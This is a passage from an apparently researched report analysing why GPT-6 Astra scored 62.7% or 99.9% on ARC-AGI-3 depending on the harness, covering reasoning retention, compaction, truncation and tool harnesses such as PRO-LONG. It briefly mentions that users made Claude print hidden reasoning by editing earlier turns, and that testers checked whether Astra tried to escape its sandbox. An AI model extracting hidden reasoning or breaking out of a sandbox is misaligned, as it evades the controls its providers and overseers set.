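- The software can let OpenAI keep the record. OpenAI stores each response, for 30 days by default, and gives it an identifier. The next request contains this identifier, in a field called `previous_response_id`, and the new frame. OpenAI restores the rest, including the reasoning, although the software has to resend any standing instruction that it supplied in the API's separate instructions field.
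- The software can keep the record itself. OpenAI then encrypts the reasoning and returns it with the visible reply. The software puts both back in their original order in the next request. OpenAI decrypts the reasoning in memory, uses it for the next response and discards it.

The model gets the same reasoning whether a request uses the identifier or returns the encrypted items. OpenAI used the identifier in its July tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize probably had to return encrypted items in its official runs, because it requires every provider to agree not to retain data from the Semi-Private games, and OpenAI automatically turns off storage for organisations with such an agreement.

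The adapter preserves what ARC Prize calls an "opaque reasoning state", which the harness can store and send back but can't read. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (2025) gives an example in which a model is asked about the weather in Paris. Its encrypted reasoning is a string of well over a thousand characters, unreadable without OpenAI's key.

Coffey and Mital say OpenAI hides the reasoning because it may contain hallucinations or harmful content that a model would leave out of its final answer, and because it could help competitors. As a result, nobody at ARC Prize can check what Astra carried from move to move in its best runs. A developer can request a summary of the reasoning, and each response shows whether reasoning from earlier turns was eligible for use. A tester can therefore confirm that retention was switched on, but not which rules or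 plans it preserved.

### When a move counts as a turn

Using the Responses API does not guarantee that a model gets its earlier reasoning back. OpenAI divides conversations into turns, each of which starts with a user message and ends with the model's final answer. In between, the model can call tools any number of times, and each result goes back to the model in a new request within the same turn. If a harness presents the game as a tool, the whole game can be one turn. If it sends every frame as a new user message and the model answers in text, each move is a separate turn.

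By default, OpenAI's older models received reasoning from the current turn only, even if the software sent back all of it. According to OpenAI's current reasoning guide, GPT-5.6 models instead use whatever reasoning is available from earlier turns, and developers can choose either behaviour with the `reasoning.context` setting. The setting has no effect unless the earlier reasoning items are part of the chain, so it would not help a harness that sends back only visible text.

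OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone can download, follow the older pattern. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers to keep the reasoning after a tool call and drop it after a final answer. The replies that ARC Prize's software accepts look more like final answers than tool calls, so a developer who followed these rules in such a harness would discard the reasoning after every move.

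### Better play for less money

OpenAI noticed that when it kept GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, the model followed more coherent strategies and spent less time thinking before each action, because it didn't have to interpret the game from scratch. A model that still has its plan makes fewer wasted moves, which raises the score, and needs fewer tokens to choose the next move, which lowers the cost.

Retention could also do harm, since it preserves wrong theories along with right ones. A model that misunderstands a game on level one might do better on level two without its earlier reasoning. This can't have been a serious problem for Astra, given its near-perfect scores in every adapter run.

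The runs at the effort setting "none" do not seem to fit this account. If Astra did no private reasoning in those runs, the adapter had none to retain, yet Astra scored far higher with the adapter. Astra may have reasoned in those runs after all, which would explain the gain. By November, OpenAI's guide stated that Astra does not support "none" and that requests using it return an error. OpenAI may have removed the option after ARC Prize's tests, or ARC Prize's "none" may mean that its software omitted the setting and Astra used its default effort. The default is medium for several related models, and in the Standard harness Astra's score and cost at "none" were close to those at "medium". A medium default would also explain why Astra scored twice as high at "none" as at "low".

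The effect on cost is less clear, because retained reasoning makes every later request longer. OpenAI charges for all the earlier input in a chain on every request, even when the software sends only an identifier. Retention therefore saves money only if it shortens later reasoning enough to offset the charge for the extra input.

The calculation below uses invented token counts for ten moves at the start of a game. Each frame takes 4,000 tokens and each visible reply takes 100. If its earlier reasoning is discarded, the model generates 3,000 tokens of reasoning on every move. If the reasoning is retained, the model generates 3,000 on the first move and 500 on each of the other nine. The calculation uses Astra's prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, which include private reasoning.

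| | Reasoning discarded | Reasoning retained |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens, all ten requests | 224,500 | 269,500 |
| Output tokens, all ten requests | 31,000 | 8,500 |
| Cost without caching | $3.80 | $3.12 |
| Cost with caching | $2.42 | $1.46 |

Keeping the reasoning increases input tokens by 20% and cuts output tokens by 73%. Since an output token costs five times as much as an input token, the total cost falls by 18%.

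Caching increases the saving. When a request begins with exactly the same text as a recent one, OpenAI can reuse its earlier processing of that text and charge less for it. In a chained game, each request starts with everything in the previous one, so most of the input qualifies. The last row assumes that previously sent input costs a quarter of the normal price, as it did for OpenAI's o4-mini in 2025, and that OpenAI charges full price the first time a reply or reasoning appears as input. Costs fall in both columns, but the advantage of retention grows from 18% to 40% because caching reduces the cost of rereading old reasoning.

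OpenAI also reports that developers use the cache better with the Responses API than with Chat Completions, but its pages give different figures for the improvement. According to OpenAI's 2025 article, cache use rose from 40% to 80%. Coffey and Mital describe it as 40% to 80% better, which could be a much smaller gain.

Keeping private reasoning does not always save money. At these prices, generating a token costs as much as rereading it five times, or 20 times at the cached rate. In a game of several hundred moves, the model might reread its early reasoning far more often than that. Keeping the reasoning then saves money only if the model thinks much less on later moves or finishes the game in fewer moves. The growing record also has to be compacted eventually.

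Models do seem to think much less when their earlier reasoning is kept. In OpenAI's July tests, GPT-5.6 Sol needed about a sixth as many output tokens, although OpenAI had also turned on compaction. Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking* says of its own models that dropping earlier reasoning "can significantly increase output tokens". Anthropic's *Steering thinking* adds that when a model uses tools, most of the reasoning usually comes in the first request after new user input, and later requests sometimes contain none.

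### Is the Standard harness an unfamiliar condition?

OpenAI objects to discarding the reasoning both because information is lost and because it trains its models with their reasoning retained. It also deploys them that way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. On this argument, the Standard harness tests a model under conditions that differ from both its training and its normal use.

The main evidence is OpenAI's statement. The company knows how it trains its models, but it had a disappointing score to explain and a newer API to promote. Its default settings support the claim for recent models, since GPT-5.6 uses reasoning from earlier turns unless a developer turns this off.

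OpenAI said almost the opposite about older models. In May 2025, it told developers that they didn't need to return the reasoning from earlier turns of an ordinary conversation, because "the model is trained to produce the best output without them". The model did need its reasoning back during a turn with tool calls. As late as June 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models* illustrated a multi-step conversation in which the reasoning tokens "are discarded". The train-as-deployed argument has therefore held for long tasks with tools since at least 2025, but apparently for separate turns only since GPT-5.6. Astra came out after that change, so the argument probably applies to it.

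GPT-5.5 works without reasoning from earlier turns by default, so a harness that discards this reasoning should have been less unlike its usual conditions than it was for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5 still scored only 0.4%, which suggests that a model can do very badly in the Standard harness for reasons other than unfamiliarity. This is not strong evidence, because GPT-5.5 was also a weaker model in other ways and would have had its reasoning available during long tasks with tools.

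Other benchmarks don't settle the matter either. OpenAI found that returning the reasoning improved results by about 3% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software. Coffey and Mital report 5% for GPT-5 on TAUBench, which simulates customer service with tools. These gains are much smaller than the gap between Astra's two scores, even if the adapter's other feature accounts for some of that gap. This is probably because in programming, much of what the model has worked out is also in the code and test results, which stay in the visible record. In ARC-AGI-3, the rules of the game aren't in the record unless the model writes them down.

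An experiment could separate the effects of unfamiliarity and lost information by running two versions of the same model in the Standard harness, one of them trained to work from its notes alone. If that version did much better, OpenAI's argument would explain most of the gap. OpenAI could run this experiment, but outside researchers can't because they can't retrain Astra.

### Claude and Gemini

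Anthropic and Google also let developers return earlier reasoning in encrypted form. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a developer guide with the same title as the support article, explains that Claude can build on its earlier reasoning when the software sends Claude's "thinking blocks" back unchanged. Google's *Thought signatures* describes the equivalent for Gemini.

| Provider | How earlier reasoning returns | If the software leaves it out |
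|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The software sends an identifier or returns encrypted items | The model continues without it |
| Anthropic | The software returns encrypted thinking blocks | Claude continues without it and may use more output tokens |
| Google | The software returns encrypted thought signatures | In a turn with tool calls, Gemini 3 models return an error; in a text conversation they continue, possibly with worse results |

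A harness that sends back only visible text removes the earlier reasoning of all three companies' models. The interface is the same for each, but it may handicap some more than others, because a model that tends to explain itself in its visible replies loses less than one that reasons almost entirely in private. Under Google's rule, a harness that treated moves as tool calls would have to return Gemini's signatures or the game would stop with an error, whereas a text harness can omit them without any warning.

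In July, there was a dispute over whether the test conditions had been equal. According to The Decoder, the central question was whether ARC Prize had tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an older kind of API that lacked features Claude's API already offered. If Claude Opus 5 kept its reasoning between requests and GPT-5.6 Sol did not, then Claude's lead in the official scores came partly from the difference between the APIs. Chollet accepted general-purpose settings as fair if they were available to all API users and had not been developed for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

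Providers have since made it harder to edit a conversation while keeping the model's reasoning. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic checks that everything before a thinking block is unchanged since Claude produced the block. If it isn't, the request fails or the API drops the block. Anthropic does this to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs, because users had found that editing the earlier conversation could make Claude print its hidden reasoning. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI also drops reasoning if someone has edited the text before it, but still allows deleting whole items. A harness that kept Claude's reasoning but discarded the oldest frames to save space would fail Anthropic's check.

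## Truncation and compaction of long games

Most of the text in a long game is grids, so the record outgrows its limit whether or not the harness keeps Astra's reasoning. The Standard harness then deletes the oldest messages (rolling truncation). The Provider Adapter harness uses compaction, which replaces the record with a much shorter one.

### How many moves fit

The 175,000-token limit in OpenAI's July tests can hold 42 full frames, assuming one token per cell, one frame per move and no other text. The second row of the table adds invented amounts of text. The third row covers moves that trigger an animation. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ARC Prize's harness passes on up to seven frames for such a move.

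| What each move adds | Tokens per move | Moves in 175,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One full frame | 4,096 | 42 |
| One full frame, a 100-token reply and 500 tokens of reasoning | 4,696 | 37 |
| Seven full frames | 28,672 | 6 |

Some real runs are close to the last row. In Lencevicius's Gemini runs with summarised old turns, the record reached the same limit every 5.6 to 6.9 moves on average. Gemini splits text into tokens differently from OpenAI's models, so the match may be partly luck.

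The human baselines for the 25 public games add up to 17,135 actions, an average of 685 per game. Even at one frame per action, a game of that length would take 2.8 million tokens, enough to fill the limit 16 times.

The harness's developers set the limit far below what some models accept. GPT-5.6 Sol has a context window of 1.05 million tokens, according to Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues in *You don't need long context* (2026). But an average public game would overflow that too, and a longer context doesn't necessarily help. Han and colleagues varied the limit for GPT-5.6 Sol in their own harness, which shows the model images and lets it look up old frames. The model scored highest, 99.0, with a limit of 200,000 tokens. Raising the limit to 780,000 more than tripled token use without improving the score, and halving it to 100,000 lowered the score by only 0.4 points.

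### Rolling truncation

In July, OpenAI reported that ARC Prize's harness discarded the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Lencevicius found the same limit in the 21 September code, so it almost certainly applied to Astra's Standard runs. The harness keeps as many of the most recent messages as fit. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) notes that, with this method, the model can't retrieve what the software has dropped.

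Suppose a game has six levels of 30 moves each, and the record holds the last 40 moves. On move 8, the model steps on a grey tile and finds that it reverses the controls for three moves. Levels two to four contain no grey tiles. By about move 50, the harness has dropped the frames from move 8 and any note the model wrote there. Level five starts on move 121 and has grey tiles again, but the oldest frame in the record is now from level three, so the model has to rediscover the rule. If that takes five extra moves, the level score falls from 100% to 73%, and the game score falls by about six points.

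Truncation does the most damage to rules that go unused until a much later level. A rule that the model uses on every level would survive, because its effects still appear in recent frames.

When truncation removed a fact in Lencevicius's artificial memory task, gpt-6-luna was right in every episode if it could look the fact up, and had to guess only if it couldn't. A player of ARC-AGI-3 can often recover a lost rule by testing it again, but this takes extra actions.

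Truncation also leaves the model with a nearly full context for the rest of the game, because each new frame replaces about the same amount of old text. OpenAI observed that this can slightly impair performance, an effect researchers call context rot. *Slipstream* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Du and colleagues that reported performance losses of 13.9% to 85% as the context grew, even when all the relevant information was still present.

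Deleting the oldest messages also raises costs, because it changes the beginning of each request, which makes caching much less effective. In Lencevicius's task, gpt-6-luna got 94% of its input from the cache with the full history and 48% with truncation. The truncated runs used 10% to 16% fewer tokens but cost 2.9 to 4.0 times as much. This may be one reason Astra's Standard runs cost more than its adapter runs.

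### How compaction works

OpenAI's compaction guide describes an automatic version that runs on the company's servers. In a game, it would work like this:

1. The harness sets a threshold in its requests. The guide's example uses 200,000 tokens.
2. When the conversation crosses the threshold, the server pauses the model's response and runs a compaction pass.
3. This pass produces a compaction item, which carries forward "key prior state and reasoning" in fewer tokens. The server removes older material from the context, and the model continues its response.
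4. The harness receives the compaction item along with the model's move. If it keeps its own record, it can delete everything before that item.
5. The next request contains the compaction item, whatever came after it and the new frame. If OpenAI keeps the record, the harness sends only the identifier and the new frame.

A developer can also trigger compaction at a chosen moment or send the whole conversation to a separate compaction service. The service may keep some messages word for word. In OpenAI's example, it returns the user's original request followed by the compaction item.

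The compaction item is encrypted, so a tester can't read it. It probably contains something like a written summary, because the guide refers to the model producing "the summary". ARC Prize has not said what compaction threshold it used for Astra.

| Method | What determines which information survives | When it happens | Can a tester read the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling truncation | The age of each message | On each move once the record is full | Yes |
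| OpenAI's compaction | The model, on OpenAI's servers | When the record crosses a threshold, or on request | No |
| Summary requested by the user's software | A model following the software's instructions | Whenever the software asks | Yes |
| The model's own notes | The model | In its reply to each move | Yes |

Compaction has an advantage over notes because the model can use hindsight. When it compacts the record on move 40, it can draw on the results of all 40 moves and, if the harness has retained its reasoning, on which theories it rejected and why.

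Compaction also empties most of the context, which then fills up again. In the adapter runs with Gemini, where the software requested the summaries, Lencevicius counted 132 summaries, none longer than 3,073 tokens. A summary of that length is shorter than one full frame and 98% shorter than the 175,000 tokens that triggered it. If the record grows steadily between compactions, the context is about half full on average.

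### What compaction loses

Such a large reduction has to leave something out. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that compaction usually removes 90% to 99% of tokens, and warns that a model may keep different things each time. *KVMem* (2026) explains that no summariser can entirely avoid losing information that matters later, because two different histories can produce the same summary. If a later decision depends on the difference, the summary won't contain the information needed to make it. To prevent this, the model would have to know in advance which details will matter.

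Belcak and colleagues give the example of an agent that tosses coins and later has to report the result of a particular toss. A summary of fixed length will eventually lose some results. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, ran a similar test on Anthropic's compaction service. They gave it a list of 15,000 items, told it that they would later ask only whether a given item was on the list, and then did so. The error rate was close to that of random guessing. A Bloom filter of the same size, a standard data structure for this task, did much better. The test was harsh, because an agent rarely needs to remember thousands of separate items.

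Repeated compaction loses more information. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) explains that each summary is the only record of the moves it covers, and that the next summary builds on it. If the model writes "blue plates open doors" after one coincidence, the next summary may repeat the claim without the evidence. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) adds that the model can't detect such errors from the compacted context alone.

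The timing of compaction also matters. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) criticises both common approaches: waiting until the context is almost full leaves the model working among outdated text, while compacting at fixed intervals can interrupt a plan and erase information the model still needs. A token threshold like OpenAI's can also interrupt a plan, because it doesn't depend on where the player is in the game.

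Compaction occasionally fails. Three of Lencevicius's Gemini runs ended because the model used all 8,192 of its allowed tokens on reasoning and returned an empty summary. ARC Prize has since removed that limit from its software.

These weaknesses often make little difference. Belcak and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks of long tasks, including programming and customer service, with context limits between 8,000 and 48,000 tokens. Compared with keeping the full history, GPT-5.6 Sol's results ranged from 3.3 points worse to 4.4 points better, and Opus 4.5's from 3.7 points worse to 5.6 points better. Even when GPT-5.6 Sol had to compact after every action, it lost only 2.0 points on one programming benchmark and 3.3 on another. But the programming results may not carry over to ARC-AGI-3, because a model in the Provider Adapter harness has no files to reread.

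### Compaction in ARC-AGI-3

The results from the games also favour compaction. Lencevicius compared dropping old turns with summarising them, keeping the invitation to take notes and discarding private reasoning in both cases. Gemini averaged 63.1% with summaries and 9.2% when the harness dropped old turns. Summaries raised the score from 18% to 100% in ft09 and from 5% to 100% in sb26, but only from 6% to 11% in r11l. The size of the improvement is very uncertain, because the adapter was already known to help in these games and two truncated runs of ft09 differed by 40 points.

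Han and colleagues found a smaller gain across all 25 public games. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 51.7 to 65.8 when they replaced separate requests and truncation with one continuous conversation and compaction. Some of this gain may come from the continuous conversation, which could also have preserved the model's reasoning.

An agent can still score well with truncation if it stores its important conclusions elsewhere. The Duck, the winning entry in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026), drops its oldest messages when its context fills. But according to Lencevicius, it also carries a structured note about the game's world, goals and open questions from turn to turn.

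### Why these games may suit compaction

ARC Prize describes the games' mechanics and goals as deterministic and closed-ended. This probably makes the games unusually easy to compact, but that is an inference, not an experimental result.

In a deterministic game, the same action in the same state always has the same effect. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how the foundation validated the games by replaying recorded actions and checking that the engine reproduced the results. A record of 42 full frames contains about 172,000 cells, but because the game is deterministic, anyone who knows the rules, the starting state and the moves can reconstruct them all. A model that has understood the game therefore loses little when the old frames disappear.

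The current frame usually shows where everything is, so the summary mainly needs the rules, the plan and anything the frame doesn't show. A few hundred words may be enough. Mistakes in the summary are also easier to catch than in many other tasks, because a wrong rule soon leads to a wrong prediction about the next frame.

This reasoning applies best once the model has worked out the rules. Until then, the old frames are evidence about the rules, and a summary may omit the observation that would have ruled out one of two theories. Old frames can also contain facts that are no longer visible. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, the board reset and the model had to retrieve four frames from the previous 22 turns to reconstruct the map.

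Compaction also can't preserve a rule that the model never found. In r11l, Gemini cleared two of the six levels whether it used truncation, summaries or the full adapter.

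## Tools, code and harnesses built for the games

Buntz described the difference between the setups behind Astra's two scores as a context-management adapter, which is more accurate than some of the other coverage. From that coverage, a reader could easily conclude that Astra had a code interpreter or a maze-solving program when it scored 99.9%. The Next Web credited the score to "a harness, not the model" and defined a harness as software that, among other things, sets which tools a model can reach. The programmer Simon Willison called the Provider Adapter OpenAI's "custom" harness. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, a post by the makers of an open-source toolkit for AI agents, says Astra "needed a custom harness".

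By default, ARC Prize enables no added tools, including code execution. It specifically rules out web search because a search could leak Semi-Private games to the web. Its September post suggests that Astra's adapter runs followed this default, though the configuration file, which has to declare any exception, would be the most direct evidence. The post listed only retained reasoning and compaction as features of the adapter, and described a code sandbox as part of a separate test in a third harness. ARC Prize would have had little reason to single out the sandbox if the adapter had one too.

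The foundation acknowledged in *ARC-AGI-3* that a model could use tools of its own behind the provider's API, where testers can't see them. Nothing suggests that Astra did. As far as the published record shows, Astra could only reason, write and choose a move in both headline runs.

### PRO-LONG: a complete log and a way to search it

The third harness was PRO-LONG, which four researchers at Duke University designed for long tasks. The previous methods all decide at some point what a model may forget. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, avoid that decision by keeping everything in a file outside the context window:

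1. After each action, the harness adds an entry to a log. The entry contains the action's number, the level, the attempt, the model's short plan, the action itself and the complete new grid.
2. The model runs inside a coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. It can read the log, search it for a phrase or write a Python program to analyse it.
3. The model writes a list of up to 20 actions to a second file.
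4. The harness carries them out, extends the log and calls the model again.

Logs of the game g50t grew to more than 320,000 lines, and the model read only a small part of them at a time. If a grey tile from level one reappears on level five, the model can search the logs for what happened the first time.

Fox and colleagues tested the design on the 25 public games, with a limit of 500 actions per game. They also varied which tools GPT-5.5 had.

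| What GPT-5.5 could use | Score |
|---|---|
| All tools, but no log | 24.0% |
| The log, read-only | 23.1% |
| The log and text search | 27.2% |
| The log, text search and Python | 38.3% |
| The log and all tools, including writing and editing files | 41.2% |

The log without code raised the score about as much as code without the log, and the two together raised it by about 17 points. Notes mattered mainly when the model had no complete record to go back to. Being able to write files, which a model needs for keeping notes, added only 2.9 points once it had the log and Python. Deleting the model's own files after every call made almost no difference with the log (40.7%), but lowered the score by about four points without it.

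The log helped much more in some games than in others. It helped little in sb26 and cd82, where the current grid shows most of what a player needs. In m0r0, the player steers two blocks through a maze at once. GPT-5.5 averaged 34.2% there without the log and scored 100% in all five runs with it. The model wrote a program that searched the combined positions of both blocks and found routes of more than 50 moves.

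With Anthropic's stronger Fable 5 and a limit of 500 actions per game, PRO-LONG scored 82.1% when Fox and colleagues took the better of two runs for each game. That limit is tight, since the human baseline for an average public game is 685 actions. Raising it to 2,000 actions lifted the score to 97.4%, and a single run at the higher limit scored 94.6%.

### Astra's programs for tu93

When ARC Prize ran Astra in PRO-LONG, the model wrote new programs for each game. Some turned the grid into a list of objects, some simulated the game, and others searched for a route or planned several moves ahead. In longer runs, Astra combined these programs into small software libraries. ARC Prize saw no sign that Astra tried to break out of the sandbox.

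In tu93, the maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra extended its code as the game became more complex. It first wrote `maze_solver.py` for navigation, then added rules for combat in `combat_solver.py`, and then modelled the patrols in `patrol_solver.py`. A fourth program, `sync_state.py`, checked Astra's predictions against what happened in the game.

A common method for such problems is breadth-first search, which PRO-LONG agents used in other games. Suppose a maze has 400 positions and nothing in it moves. The program lists every position the player can reach in one move, then in two, and so on until it reaches the exit. The first route it finds is the shortest. A patrol complicates this because a corridor that is safe on move three may be deadly on move four. If the patrol repeats its path every six moves, the program has to search 400 × 6 = 2,400 combinations of position and patrol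 step. A computer can do this in a fraction of a second, while a person would find it exhausting.

The search depends on the program's rules being correct. If the real patrol turns round one cell earlier than the simulated one, the shortest route may lead into it. A check like the one in `sync_state.py` can catch the error as soon as a frame differs from the prediction. Fable 5 did something similar in s5i5. It replayed the logged actions through its own simulator, compared the results with the recorded grids and corrected a rule.

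None of this computation lowers the score, because *ARC-AGI-3* explicitly excludes tool calls from the action count. A model with a simulator can therefore walk into a simulated guard a thousand times without adding to its count, while the human testers had to plan in their heads. For this reason, ARC Prize treats PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

ARC Prize described Astra's programs but gave no PRO-LONG score alongside the 62.7% and 99.9% results. Such a score would have been little evidence of the tools' value, because Astra had already reached 99.9% without them and so evidently didn't need `patrol_solver.py` to get past a patrol.

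### Other harnesses on the public games

By the developers' own accounts, weaker models gained far more from such tools and harnesses. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a system that lets a model rewrite its own instructions, memory, reusable programs and helper agents as it plays. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, presents Schema, in which the model writes each game's rules as a program and uses that program to plan. NVIDIA adapted AVO, an agent it first used to speed up code for graphics chips. Strands Agents combined its own toolkit with PRO-LONG's design.

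| System | Model | What it adds | Self-reported score, public games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual Harness | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Editable instructions, memory, programs and helper agents | 20.54% |
| PRO-LONG | Claude Fable 5 | Complete log, code and files | 94.6% |
| Schema | Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | Custom tools for building and testing a simulator | 98.98% |
| Strands | Claude Opus 5 | PRO-LONG's log, a command line, text search and files | 99.95% |
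| AVO | Claude Opus 5 | Persistent memory and a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls | 100.00% |

The table can't rank the harnesses because the models they used differ too much. Continual Harness, for example, is at the bottom but used the oldest model. Karten's comparison of Continual Harness with Hermes, another agent system, is more informative because both used the same Gemini model. Hermes scored lower, at 8.25%, although it completed more levels (70 against 64). On the levels it completed, Hermes averaged 15.3 times as many actions as the human baseline, a pace that earns 0.4% of a level's points, while Continual Harness averaged 1.48 times as many.

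Karten credits saved programs, which supplied 62% of Continual Harness's moves. Hermes kept rewriting similar programs and saved something in only about 13 of its 18,717 tool calls. The stopping rules make the difference in pace look larger than it is, because Continual Harness had to stop at five times the baseline number of actions on a level, while Hermes could continue to 10,000 actions. The rules affect the scores less, since levels completed very slowly add almost nothing to the score.

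Strands Agents and NVIDIA both used the public games but compare their results with Claude Opus 5's official score of about 30%, which ARC Prize verified on the Semi-Private set. NVIDIA also used a different reasoning setting. It warns that the difference doesn't measure AVO's contribution, although it writes in its subtitle that AVO lifted Opus 5 "from a 30% model baseline to 100%". The public games had been available for four months when Opus 5 came out, so the model may have seen material about them in training. Schema's score has another advantage, because Zeng and colleagues used a stronger model to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the higher result.

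Even so, these systems play very well. AVO completed all 183 public levels in 6,624 actions, 61% fewer than the combined human baselines. VISTA, the harness by Han and colleagues, needed 7,542 actions with the same model.

The Strands result is the most relevant to Astra's two scores. In the code that Strands Agents published, the harness creates a new agent for each batch of moves, so Opus 5 starts each batch without the previous conversation or its earlier private reasoning. It relies instead on the log and its own files, including the 734 scripts it wrote across the 25 games. Opus 5 still reached the top of the scale, as Astra did with retained reasoning and no files. A model apparently needs some good way to preserve what it has learned, though not necessarily OpenAI's.

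### What the Duke harness showed

ARC Prize had studied the problem before these systems existed. It hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and then tested the harnesses on the full public set. On a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke. On bp35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

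In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation concluded that Opus 4.6 could read the grids well enough to play, which the 97.1% clearly supports. It also concluded that a specially engineered harness doesn't carry over from games its designers have seen to games they haven't. The example is weak evidence for this second conclusion, because tr87 isn't one of the three games either. By the paper's own account, the researchers had seen neither game, so the harness succeeded on one unfamiliar game and failed on another.

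The failure may have been due more to the game, bp35, than to the harness. Most human testers didn't finish bp35 either, and Fox and colleagues spent $298 on that game alone with Fable 5. AVO and Strands have since completed it with Opus 5, so the harness may have needed a better model.

### Competition entries on unpublished games

Scores on unpublished games are better evidence that a harness works on games its developers haven't seen. The ARC Prize 2026 competition provides some of these scores. Entrants may prepare for the benchmark as thoroughly as they like, but their software must run without internet access on limited hardware, which excludes commercial models such as Astra.

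The Duck, Tufa Labs' winning entry at the first milestone in June, used a small open-weight model, Qwen 3.6 27B, that played by writing and running Python. According to ARC Prize, the team found that hand-made tools hurt the model's performance and that letting it improvise worked better. The second-placed entry, Reki, chose actions directly from pictures of the grid, with hard-coded rules that steered exploratory clicks towards small, rare-coloured shapes that looked like buttons. The third, forge, could generate several candidate moves and pick the best, but its highest-scoring run had all the extra features switched off. Its author also found that results on the public games poorly predicted leaderboard scores.

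Tufa Labs went on to win the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* after the results came out on 4 December. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports that another top-ranked system reached 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Despite the leaderboard's name, that score doesn't come from the 25 public games. The two scores come from different leaderboards, so the higher one did not beat the winner.

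Frieder's system runs an open model inside Codex on a single graphics card. Its agents test ideas in short batches of moves and keep files of confirmed rules, reusable scripts and rejected hypotheses. Astra's published notes did not include rejected hypotheses. One submission also used weights that Frieder had trained further by reinforcement learning, though not on the test games. Frieder attributes the performance to many complementary choices rather than any one component.

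Both scores are higher than Astra's 62.7% in the Standard harness, although the models are far smaller. The games were different and the entrants had months to prepare for this one benchmark, so the scores don't show that the small models are better players than Astra. They suggest that good memory and code can make up for a large difference in the underlying model.

### Features, tools and engineering for the games

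These systems add three kinds of component, and a single harness can contain all of them:

- General-purpose features manage the model's context in any long task. Retained reasoning and compaction are examples. They preserve the model's work but don't do any of it.
- General tools let the model work outside its own reasoning. A Python interpreter is as useful for fixing software as for escaping a maze.
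- Game-specific engineering is anything that someone prepared with ARC-AGI-3 in mind, such as Reki's rules for clicking, a set of strategy hints or training on similar games.

ARC Prize describes the Provider Adapter as adding only general-purpose features. Chollet drew a similar line in July between general settings and those developed for the benchmark. ARC Prize's April paper was stricter about tools and counted even a designer's choice of which tools to include as a possible form of overfitting to the benchmark.

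Whether a program counts as game-specific engineering also depends on who wrote it and when. Astra wrote `patrol_solver.py` while playing tu93, using what it had learned in that game, so the program is part of the performance being tested even though it is useless in other games. The same file would have been game-specific engineering if a developer had supplied it beforehand.

A model can also do that engineering. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026), models built a complete harness, played five development games with it and revised the code twice. Results across 27 attempts ranged from zero to nearly perfect, and revisions sometimes failed to generalise or broke something that had worked. A harness built this way is still preparation for the benchmark, even though a model wrote it.

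PRO-LONG is a borderline case. Its log and tools are general, and they also helped in NetHack, a dungeon game with very different rules. Over five consecutive episodes with GPT-5.6, the average best score was 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. But PRO-LONG's instructions for ARC-AGI-3, about 30 lines long, also include advice that most games have a step limit or timer, that connected areas of colour might be players, walls or goals, and that the model should try only one or two actions when testing an idea. The model also gets an instruction to use as few actions as possible, whereas the official harness gives models no information about how ARC Prize scores them.

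This advice is game-specific engineering by the definition above. It can't explain the 17 points that GPT-5.5 gained from the log, because Fox and colleagues gave the same advice to the agent without a log. It may explain some of that agent's 24.0% score, but they published no experiment without the advice.

Much longer instructions seem to add little. WorldModeler, a rival harness with a prompt of about 600 lines, image input and helper agents, scored 45.1% with GPT-5.5, compared with PRO-LONG's 41.2%, but used 5.8 times as many tokens, weighted by price. The real difference in scores could be close to zero, because WorldModeler's figure comes from one run per game and PRO-LONG's average has a margin of 3.5 points.

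## How much of the gap the harness explains

According to The Next Web's headline, Astra's 99.9% "came from a harness, not the model". The argument is that Astra's weights were the same in both runs and only the harness differed, so the harness caused the gap.

The first premise is almost certainly true. Nothing suggests that the checkpoint, a saved version of a model's weights, changed between ARC Prize's runs. The Next Web reported that OpenAI named the checkpoint as one of the things that can shift a score by a few points, but a shift of that size would be far too small to explain the gap.

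The harness explains most of the 37.2-point gap between the two headline scores. The two runs also used different effort settings, but at equal effort the gap is still at least 35.9 points. The harness involved several changes at once. The adapter kept private reasoning, compacted long records and, at least in the September code, left out the sentence inviting the model to take notes. One or more of these changes raised Astra's score by 36 to 80 points, depending on the effort setting.

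The argument therefore explains the gap, but not the 99.9% itself. If a short-sighted student scores 60 in an exam without glasses and 95 with them, the glasses explain the extra 35 marks but not the whole 95, because another student could wear the same glasses and fail. All twelve of ARC Prize's runs used Astra, so they can't show how another model would have done with the adapter.

The same reasoning also supports the opposite headline. In the Standard harness at max effort, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. If only the model differed, the 55-point gain came from the model, not the harness. The Next Web called this the like-for-like comparison and "an enormous jump", which is hard to reconcile with its headline.

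### GPT-5.6 Sol with the same two features

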